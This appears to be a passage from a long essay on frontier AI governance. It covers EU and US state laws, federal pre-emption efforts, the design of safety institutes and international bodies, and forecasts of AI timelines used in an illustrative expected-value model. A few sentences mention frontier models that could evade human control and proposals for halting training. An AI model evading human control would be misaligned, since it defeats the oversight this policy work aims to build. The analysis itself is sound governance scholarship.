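| Maximum fine | 3% of annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

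There is good evidence that company practice shaped these laws. The findings at the start of SB 53 describe frameworks as an existing industry practice that some developers did not follow well enough. Some details also carried over from the companies' frameworks. Pistillo notes that Anthropic set a threshold for models able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had thresholds for speeding up AI research. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among its sources of serious risk. A regulator starting from nothing in 2023 might not have thought of automated AI research, though it would certainly have thought of biological weapons.

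Wording from repealed and vetoed measures also reappeared in later legislation. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 uses the same number and phrase, although Trump had revoked the order before SB 53 became law. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a "safety and security protocol". The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same term.

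SB 53 also avoids one of the EU's difficulties by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Its drafters could take this requirement from recent debates about frontier AI and did not have to fit it into a law about products.

The expert group's guidelines took just over five years to become part of a statute, while the first company framework took two. The frameworks also needed fewer changes, because AI had changed less in the meantime and the companies and legislators were concerned with the same kind of model. An early choice seems to carry over best when the gap is short, so rules written a decade in advance may carry over poorly. This also gives unusual influence to whoever acts just before legislators do. In this case it was the developers, and SB 53 lets them set many of their own thresholds. A developer can even rewrite its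 framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons for them.

### Delay and pre-emption

Legislatures can also undo their own laws. The EU amended the AI Act before most of its rules on high-risk uses applied. Businesses and policymakers had complained that the Act made European companies less competitive, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026.

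The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules on high-risk uses and narrows one of the definitions that determine which systems those rules cover. An AI system in a machine is now a "safety component" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Software that merely makes the machine more convenient does not qualify. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it. Lewis Silkin adds that machinery will have its own AI rules instead of coming directly under the AI Act.

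The same law also added to the Act a ban on AI systems intended for making sexual images of real people without their consent, a use that had become common since 2024. It clarified that the EU AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, supervises many of the systems that developers build on their own models.

As a result, the duties for advanced models, which legislators added late, became enforceable before most of the rules on high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal. This counts against the strong reading of early influence. Legislators changed important parts of the Act in eight months, whereas the EU took eight years after the 2018 court ruling to adopt a narrower category for gene-edited plants. Far fewer companies had built their business around the AI rules, so there was less resistance to changing them. Legislators who want to rewrite the research exemption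 will probably find it easiest to do so soon.

Congress can pre-empt American state AI laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband funding.

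An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Senate vote shows that states have powerful defenders. But the ban would have applied to laws that had not yet been enacted, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the ban had passed, the companies' frameworks might have stayed voluntary in the United States, and the early drafting in both states would have had little effect. Developers that sell their models in Europe would still have had to comply with the AI Act.

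## Public bodies: adapting old ones or building new ones for frontier AI

The body that enforces a law on frontier AI may have been created for a different job. The European Commission had supervised markets for decades before it took on advanced AI models. Britain put its AI testers inside a ministry, and the United States put its testers inside a measurement laboratory. In 2020 and 2021, researchers were already debating how far governments could rely on existing institutions and whether a badly designed new one might do more harm than having none.

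### One central body or many

By 2020 many international organisations dealt with some part of AI. The International Labour Organization looked at its effects on work, and diplomats had spent years discussing autonomous weapons. Political scientists call a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge a regime complex. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether governments should keep this arrangement or put AI under one institution, as they had put most trade under the WTO.

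A central body would have more power than several separate ones. The WTO, for example, has influenced environmental treaties, whose negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. A central body would also be cheaper to take part in, since a small country or a charity can send an expert to one headquarters but not to a dozen.

However, central bodies take a long time to build. In the trade talks of 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expected AI to be a hard case because a few states led in the technology and companies knew more about it than governments did. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and it may have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris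 Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

Cihon and colleagues warned that locking in a poorly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective organisation that survives can block better ones, and a public collapse could discredit later proposals. A patchwork of separate bodies is safer in this respect because all of them would have to fail at once. Cihon and colleagues remained open to a central body, but thought its value would depend on details such as sunset clauses and a manageable mandate. For the time being, they recommended watching whether existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated, and filled gaps on their own initiative.

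A design can also spread from one institution to another. A convention on air pollution set numerical targets with deadlines. Negotiators borrowed this approach for the Montreal Protocol and then for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and most countries still frame their Paris Agreement pledges this way. The format has lasted much longer than the Montreal Protocol's first target for CFCs.

In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) applied this concern to the institutions that governments were about to create. Stix argued that the composition of these institutions would "constrain" or "catalyse" later governance, because governments would have to deal with new AI systems through whatever bodies they had. Experts disagreed about how AI would develop, so governments could not rely on forecasts to design suitable bodies in advance.

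Stix nevertheless thought that building a new institution might often be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one. If both claims are right, organisations will probably accumulate, since each new body will also become hard to reform.

Stix described four roles for such a body. A *coordinator* brings together work done elsewhere, an *analyser* collects evidence for decision-makers, a *developer* drafts policy, and an *investigator* checks whether companies and governments obey the rules. An investigator is mostly useful once there are binding rules to enforce. Stix's example was an imagined European AI Agency, which seemed likely enough to appear within ten years but far enough off that people could still influence its design.

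### Two bodies from the early years

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of a more ambitious proposal for an international panel on AI, which Canada and France made in 2018. The United States vetoed the panel at the G7 in 2019, and negotiations moved to the OECD. In June 2020, 15 founding members, including the United States, launched GPAI. It organised experts into working groups on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work, and the OECD hosted its secretariat.

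*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 GPAI had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful governance initiatives. China was not a member. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI programme to form a 44-member partnership that kept the GPAI name. The forum has lasted, but it has had little to do with governing frontier AI. When the British government became worried about advanced models in 2023, it called a separate summit and set up its own institute.

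The abandoned panel may have been the greater loss. Governments still needed shared scientific advice, and in August 2025, six years after the American veto, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. A panel that started in 2019 would have had several years to build a reputation before ChatGPT appeared, which might have made later agreement easier. It might equally have spent those years on questions that language models made obsolete.

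The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced a more definite result. In 2019 it set up an ad hoc committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. A successor committee negotiated the convention with the research exemption described in the last section. The Council adopted it in May 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among those that signed it that September.

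The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves each country much choice in how to deal with private companies, excludes national security and creates no inspectors to visit AI developers. Roberts and colleagues point out that countries have been slow to ratify the Council's conventions, and that some states outside the drafting process have refused to join. The convention's most useful feature for frontier AI may be the regular conference of its members, which could take on new problems as the ozone treaties did, though it has not yet done so.

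### The case for new institutions

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) explained why the most capable models might need their own rules and regulators. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control.

They identified three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, so a regulator that waits for a finished product may act too late. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably prevent people from misusing it. And if the model leaks or the developer publishes it, copies can spread faster than anyone can recall them. The remedies regulators use for ordinary faulty products, including recalls, work poorly here.

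Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted a regulator to see what developers were doing before release. Companies would register advanced projects, assess their risks and let outside experts examine the models. A supervisory authority could punish violations, or the government could require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. Anderljung and colleagues welcomed self-regulation as a first step but did not expect it to be enough.

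Most regulators in 2020 were poorly equipped for this work because they dealt with particular uses of AI. A medicines agency could assess software that reads scans, but it had no reason to employ people who could test whether a chatbot gives useful advice on nerve agents, and no right to enter an AI company before there was a medical product to examine. Another agency might know about chemical weapons but nothing about language models. If each agency examined only its own sector, nobody would be responsible for the model as a whole.

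The gaps were wider internationally. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions that international bodies might perform and found existing efforts for only three. The OECD, GPAI and others were building agreement on risks and opportunities, ISO and IEC were writing standards, and a few countries restricted exports of advanced chips. Its table listed no one who monitored compliance or helped countries put safety standards into practice.

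Ho and colleagues outlined four institutions that could fill the gaps: a scientific commission, a standards and monitoring organisation, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. They left open whether these should be new or develop from existing organisations. They expected adequate monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way around part of that difficulty. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than individual companies or models, by checking whether each country's own regulator enforced agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones, which would give governments a commercial reason to join. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which an international body audits national authorities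 and leaves them to inspect the airlines.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes putting pressure on countries by barring those without a certified system of regulation from importing the advanced chips that frontier training requires. This would build on existing American export controls, but those controls aim to hold China back. A government that has been subject to them may doubt that the same tool now serves everyone's safety.

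The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They favour using it, but argue that even people who disagree should want the option. An international halt would require governments to know where the relevant chips are, check what people are using them for, and agree in advance on who can give the order.

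Barnett and Scher present this as a research agenda, and many of its roughly 400 questions are basic. They ask whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could legally do so, and which existing agency should be in charge. They also ask how to weigh the danger of acting too late against the harm of a false alarm. They compare four strategies and judge that a coordinated halt still carries a moderate risk of locking in a bad outcome, such as an authoritarian regime, though less than an American national project would.

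The table compares the main functions in these proposals with what governments have.

| Function | What public bodies offered around 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | General guidance and tests of particular products | British and American teams test models by agreement, and the EU can demand access |
| Licensing | Licences for drugs, aircraft and reactors | No licence for frontier models under EU, Californian or New York law |
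| Incident reporting | Reports on faulty products and data breaches | Duties in EU, Californian and New York law |
| Power to halt training | None specific to AI | None in those laws, though the EU can restrict a model's sale |
| International verification | Inspection of nuclear material | No equivalent for AI |

These functions depend on each other. An agency can't sensibly halt a training run unless it can test for danger, and it can't test a model that the developer keeps from it. If only one country can halt training runs, a company may train its model somewhere else. This dependence is the best reason to think that small additions to many existing bodies will not be enough, because each body could do its own part well and the arrangement could still fail.

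### The case for strengthening what exists

Roberts and colleagues accept that global AI governance is weak, but they prefer to repair existing international institutions before adding new ones. They describe two kinds of obstacle. Governments compete over AI and distrust each other, and international organisations have mandates that overlap and procedures that have not adapted to having more member states. A new organisation would face the same distrust and might add to the overlap.

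Roberts and colleagues are especially sceptical of an "IAEA for AI". They think AI lacks a physical bottleneck like uranium. Governments also broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's existence, but there is no such agreement about AI. AI affects so many parts of life that a central regulator would need unprecedented powers, and large technology companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture it. Roberts and colleagues cite later work by Cihon, Maas and Kemp on the risk of a brittle institution, so the debate of 2020 contributed directly to this one.

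Roberts and colleagues prefer to model AI governance on climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when governments relied less on a single bargain and encouraged action by cities, companies and individual countries. Existing bodies would share information, agree on who does what and work towards goals informed by a respected source of expertise. The OECD could provide that expertise for now, ideally at the request of the more representative G20. Roberts and colleagues would allow new institutions to fill remaining gaps, but as a lower priority.

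The two sides are partly answering different questions. Roberts and colleagues consider AI as a whole, including bias, jobs and facial recognition, and no single organisation needs to manage all of that. The proposals for new institutions mostly cover a few companies that train very large models, and a body with this narrower job would not need powers over every use of AI. Roberts and colleagues also observe that the capacity to develop AI is highly concentrated, which weakens their comparison with uranium.

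It is unclear how long a chip-based bottleneck would last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $100,000 in six. An inspectorate that tracks large clusters of chips could monitor the newest models, but developers would gradually become able to reproduce older capabilities, some of which might still be dangerous, on clusters too small for it to track.

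The narrow approach also needs a workable definition of "frontier". Before the 2023 summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model qualified, and that some people in the industry claimed no model then in use did. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their own definition was too imprecise for a regulation. Legislators have since defined the boundary by training computation, which has the weaknesses described in the last section.

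Climate policy is also not a very encouraging precedent for preventing a sudden disaster. Emissions cause damage gradually, so a country that starts late can still help. But if one poorly supervised company loses control of a dangerous model, good behaviour by twenty others may not make up for it. Strengthening existing bodies seems the better plan for most AI policy, but it leaves a gap in compliance monitoring, and Roberts and colleagues do not explain how to fill it.

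### New teams inside old institutions

When governments responded to ChatGPT and its successors, they mostly created new teams within institutions they already had.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* explains that British ministers had told existing regulators to take a light approach and deal with AI where people used it. The government also had a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, founded in 2018. Stix had cited the centre's reports on the risks and opportunities of AI as an example of analysis. The government did not ask the centre to test frontier models. In 2023 it created a taskforce with an initial £100 million and recruited technical staff, some from leading AI companies. That October Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute.

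The institute was to monitor AI development and share its findings worldwide. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* predicted that neither the institute nor the summit would deliver an international regulatory framework, but called them potentially important first steps. The institute is part of the ministry for science and technology and has no statute of its own, so it tests models only if their developers cooperate. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This decision again separated near-term concerns from long-term ones, which early writers on AI governance had hoped to bring together.

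The American institute had a similar purpose, but the Commerce Department set it up within NIST, in late 2023. Congress had told NIST in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. The new institute therefore had colleagues who knew the subject and a tradition of working with industry. But NIST is not a regulator, and placing the institute there gave it no power to compel developers. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before release.

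The institute continued after President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of its work. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department dropped the word "safety" from its mission, made it the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, and asked it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The department also kept tests for risks to cybersecurity and from biological and chemical weapons in the centre's mission, and added assessments of foreign AI systems.

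This is partly conversion, which was easy because the centre had no statute, so the government could change its name and mission without a vote in Congress. Yet the technical work was useful to both administrations, because officials who wanted to promote American AI still wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The EU AI Office came closest to the agency Stix had imagined, and it arrived in less than three years. The European Parliament had called for a European AI agency in 2017 and 2019, but the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied on national authorities and a coordinating board. In January 2024 the Commission created the office inside its own digital department, staffed it with people who already worked on AI policy, and hired technical specialists. The office performs all four of Stix's roles, since it coordinates national authorities, gathers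 evidence and investigates developers, and it helped to organise the code of practice.

Stix had also wanted a body of this kind to have some political independence. The AI Office has little, because it is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. But the office gained the Commission's lawyers and its long experience investigating large companies, which a new agency would have taken years to acquire.

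| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Science and technology ministry | NIST | European Commission |
| What it inherited | A light-touch policy and no statute | Measurement expertise and voluntary standards | AI policy staff and experience of enforcement |
| What was new | A large team testing frontier models | Access to models before release | Legal powers over general-purpose models |
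| Can it compel a developer? | No | No | Yes |

The three bodies began within a few months of each other and were concerned about many of the same models, but they have very different powers. This fits Stix's view that the institutional starting point matters, but doesn't prove it, because governments also chose hosts that suited their politics. An American administration that wanted a regulator would have needed Congress to create the regulator's powers wherever it put the team.

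China relied more directly on an old regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which already controlled online content, opened a registry for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and extended it to generative AI the following year. Using an existing regulator allowed China to act quickly, but it also carried over a concern with the content AI systems show the public, which is only a small part of people's worries about frontier models.

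The institutes have coordinated better than Roberts and colleagues expected in 2024, when they described the reception of Britain's institute abroad as lukewarm and doubted that it would become a recognised centre of expertise. That November, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and the British and American institutes went on to test models together. Cihon and colleagues had asked whether existing bodies would fill gaps without a central authority. They partly did so for testing, but no member of the network gained a right to inspect developers in another country.

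### Proposals in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for frontier developers. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and evaluators would work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

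Most of this resembles what Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023. The waiting period is a newer proposal, made because AI now does a growing share of AI research. Existing American bodies could not carry out the whole plan. The centre at NIST could help with testing, but Congress would have to give an agency the power to stop a training run, and that agency would need staff able to defend the decision against a company with far more information.

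David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that can afford evaluators and withstand delays may benefit if smaller rivals cannot. Cihon and colleagues had warned of the same danger in central institutions generally. But every safety rule imposes some burden, so the objection bears more on how to draft the law than on whether to have one. A high threshold would spare small companies, and legislators could bar developers from helping choose the tests. Barnett and Scher's agenda suggests the opposite criticism, that the plan does too little. Amodei opposes a general pause, and an American law would not bind developers elsewhere.

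Prime Minister Andy Burnham has started by seeking international agreement. In September he told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" on global AI standards, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report. Norway and Finland had launched a call for international control of AI the day before, and more than 20 countries had joined it, including Germany and Canada.

Burnham set out more detail on 30 November, a day after the AI Security Institute wrote to him about the growing risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on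 these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute will publish proposed standards for discussion and offer its expertise to other countries.

This is close to what Roberts and colleagues recommended, since it uses the G20 and a national institute rather than a new world body. It also supports Stix's claim that an early institution can catalyse later governance. Without a team of government experts, Burnham would have had to rely much more on what the companies told him. But the announcement also shows the limits of the 2023 design, because he was still asking companies to be transparent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

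The main doubt is whether the leading AI powers will agree. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China. Trump rejects global AI rules, as Stan (2026) noted in *'Rise to this moment'* after Burnham's UN speech. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, adds China's ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements within the British government as obstacles. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, says Burnham's timetable may not hold, pointing to his first four months in office.

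The first guardrail also has a technical problem. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Governments could sign a compact that promises human control before anyone knows how to guarantee it. The compact might still be worthwhile if it committed them to stop when tests are inconclusive, but the four guardrails include no such commitment.

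Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to bring rich countries together on financial regulation. Brown had the advantage that the 2008 financial crisis had already happened. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that governments prepare for a comparable AI crisis by drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties in separate parts, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, so that leaders can adopt them quickly.

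The 1962 drug law also grew out of a bill drafted before a scandal, but the FDA already existed to enforce it. A treaty drafted in advance would need an organisation to verify compliance. If a crisis came in 2027, governments would probably have to turn to the testing institutes and the AI Office, none of which has a mandate to inspect developers around the world.

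## Whether the direction of influence can be foreseen

An inspection mandate that governments draft in 2026 might help them contain a dangerous AI model in 2028. It might also tie inspectors to tests that no longer detect anything important, or give officials a way to punish companies they dislike. A lasting mandate would prolong the harm as well as the benefit, so the case for early work on AI governance also depends on the last of the four premises, that people can foresee whether a choice will help or harm.

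### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Parson and colleagues described the same tension in their work on AI.

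People learn about the harms late because a young technology keeps changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become visible only as companies build it into products and sell them widely. Control becomes difficult because other things come to depend on the technology, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. A company can easily stop using a language model that only drafts emails, but it would struggle to stop once its payroll, customer service and software relied on the model.

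Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge did not specify precisely what counts as early or late. This matters for AI because a rule written in 2018 could have come too late for recommendation algorithms, which had already spread across social media, and too early for large language models, which barely existed outside research laboratories. Liebert and Schmidt also object that the dilemma treats control as something that outsiders, such as politicians, apply to a technology. Researchers make choices too, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2.

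Collingridge thought control was still possible. He expected people to make mistakes, so he advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. When the cost of a correction was unknown, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. His case studies included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, where long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure made errors expensive. The data centres that train frontier models have similar features, though a developer can replace the model itself within months.

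He was also wary of relying on a few experts. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and the safe exposure limit based on his findings was far too high. A dominant expert's mistake can make an early rule harmful, and the rule can last because few other people know enough to challenge it.

### Looking 5 to 15 years ahead

Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin proposed a way round the dilemma in an essay for *Digital Future(s)* (2020), a collection from Cambridge University's Trust & Technology Initiative. They thought work on existing AI tended to address mistakes after they had happened, such as racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole, while work on human-level AI was so abstract that it was hard to know what to do about it in 2020. They suggested studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead, which might be a "sweet spot", close enough to current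 trends for people to prepare but far enough away that the effects would not yet be entrenched.

Whittlestone and Avin also wanted to find actions that would help in many different scenarios. Finding them would take both AI researchers, who know what is technically plausible, and a wide range of other people, who know how AI might affect their own fields. Existing methods for exploring the future tended to favour either deep expertise or broad participation, so Whittlestone and Avin thought researchers would have to combine them in new ways.

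Their window runs from 2025 to 2035, so we can begin to check the idea. The essay warned about language models that run fake online personas. OpenAI had listed similar misuses in 2019, though Clark later concluded that OpenAI had misjudged their timing. Even people who knew that language models would matter could not easily work out what to do about them. European negotiators reversed the Council's early position on general-purpose AI in about two years.

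Short-range forecasts of what AI can do have been fairly good. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a detailed scenario that they and others had published in April 2025. They found that measured progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75 per cent, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. But someone who forecasts AI's abilities well may still misjudge a rule's effects, which also depend on how companies, courts and rival governments respond.

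### Decades or centuries

Even a correct 15-year forecast may seem to cover too short a period to matter. MichaelA (2020) raised this objection in a commentary on *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, posted on an online forum popular with longtermists, who give great weight to the far future when deciding what to do now. MichaelA could not see how Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples, algorithmic injustice and changing privacy norms, would be "very long-lasting" in the relevant sense of at least centuries and perhaps millions of years. If Prunkl and Whittlestone meant decades, or a century or two, MichaelA would not be very concerned if researchers neglected their questions.

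MichaelA allowed that some mechanism might carry the effects of current systems much further, but thought it unlikely.

The governance of transformative AI could be such a mechanism. As in the reply to Garfinkel's doubts about persistence, the early rule needs to last only until governments make their decisions about transformative AI, but those decisions might have effects for centuries. Prunkl and Whittlestone came close to this reply when they wrote that studying the next 5 to 10 years would help people prepare for longer-term scenarios. For example, if the privacy norms of the 2020s led voters to reject any monitoring of large computing clusters, those norms could prevent a treaty on advanced AI in 2030 even if they faded by 2050.

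The reply justifies only some near-term causes, since many rules on present systems will never affect the governance of transformative AI. It also makes prediction harder, because a longtermist has to foresee both how an early choice will change later governance and whether that change will be good in the very long run.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how persistence and foresight combine. Suppose a good choice is worth *B* if it is still in place when governments need it, *T* years from now. It survives each year with probability *r*, so it lasts long enough with probability *r*ᵀ. It has the intended effect with probability *q*, and otherwise it does an equal amount of harm, worth −*B*. A choice that disappears before year *T* is worth nothing either way. The expected value is

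*r*ᵀ × [*q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *B*] = *B* × *r*ᵀ × (2*q* − 1).

Suppose an early governance choice has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year and a 70 per cent chance of being beneficial, and that the possible benefit and harm are both 10 units. If governments need the choice after 8 years, it has a 43 per cent chance of lasting until then, and its expected value is 1.7. If they need it after 30 years, the chance is 4 per cent and the expected value is 0.17. If the choice is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, its expected value is zero no matter when governments need it, because the harm is as likely to last as the benefit. If it is more likely to be harmful, its expected value is negative, and making it more durable makes it worse.

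The two predictions that a longtermist has to make reduce *q* considerably. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the final effect is good when both are right or when two errors cancel out, which gives

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The value at 8 years then drops from 1.7 to about 0.7. This is still positive, but the value would be close to zero for someone who was only slightly better than a coin toss at each step.

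This formula also assumes that good and bad choices are equally likely to last. Pierson's argument about power gives a reason to doubt this, since a bad rule may enrich an influential group that then defends it. If harmful choices survive each year with probability 0.95 and helpful ones with probability 0.9, the value at 8 years is only 1.0. After about 16 years it becomes negative, even though the choice was more likely to help than to harm.

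### Forecasts then and now

How much weight to put on early choices depends heavily on *T*, and forecasts of *T* have changed since 2018. In a 2016 survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Together they gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 45 years, or by about 2061. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at AI conferences in summer 2018, and the median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90 per cent of human tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50.

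Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. One reason for the change was an estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

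*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates from a broader panel surveyed in April and May. The survey asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039. The panel may have been too cautious about the pace of change. Its median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

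The table applies these dates to a choice made in 2018, using the same invented values for *B*, *r* and *q*.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Years from 2018 | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Every task | About 2061 | 43 | 0.04 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mainly non-physical work | 2050 | 32 | 0.14 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research | 2027 | 9 | 1.5 |

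The milestones differ, and none exactly matches Dafoe's definition of transformative AI, so changed opinions about the pace of progress explain only part of the gap. But someone who moves their expected date from 2061 to 2027 should value the 2018 choice about 36 times as highly. Rules that seemed likely to disappear long before anyone needed them may still be in force when transformative AI arrives.

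Individual forecasts are also unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A government that timed its legislation to the latest forecast would have to keep changing its plans.

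Shorter timelines also leave less time to learn from mistakes. If transformative AI is eight years away, officials can try a rule, see how companies respond and revise it more than once, but with only one year they may have to get the rule right at the first attempt. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the European Commission to report on its first full review of the law by August 2029, two years after Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers to exist.

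If haste lowers *q* from 0.7 to 0.55, a choice that governments need in one year is worth only 0.9, about half as much as the more careful choice they need in eight. Other factors also affect *q*. Someone drafting a rule in 2026 can examine models much closer to the ones it will cover than anyone could in 2018, which should make at least some effects easier to predict.

### Keeping options open

Collingridge responded to uncertainty differently, by preferring decisions that could be corrected. Officials who doubt their forecasts can choose rules that will be easy to change and collect information that will help them choose better later.

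The invented example shows why this might work. Suppose a review removes half of all harmful choices before they do damage and keeps all the good ones. At 8 years and *q* = 0.7, the expected value rises from 1.7 to 2.4. At *q* = 0.5, it rises from zero to 1.1, so even people with no foresight can benefit if they can notice and correct their mistakes. But reviews also remove good choices. At *q* = 0.7, the gain disappears if the review removes more than about 21 per cent of them.

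This risk is high with a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. In 1994 the US Congress banned some semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A sunset clause also does not guarantee careful review. Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act before several of them lapsed in 2020. A review date carries less risk because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it, but they can ignore the review's findings.

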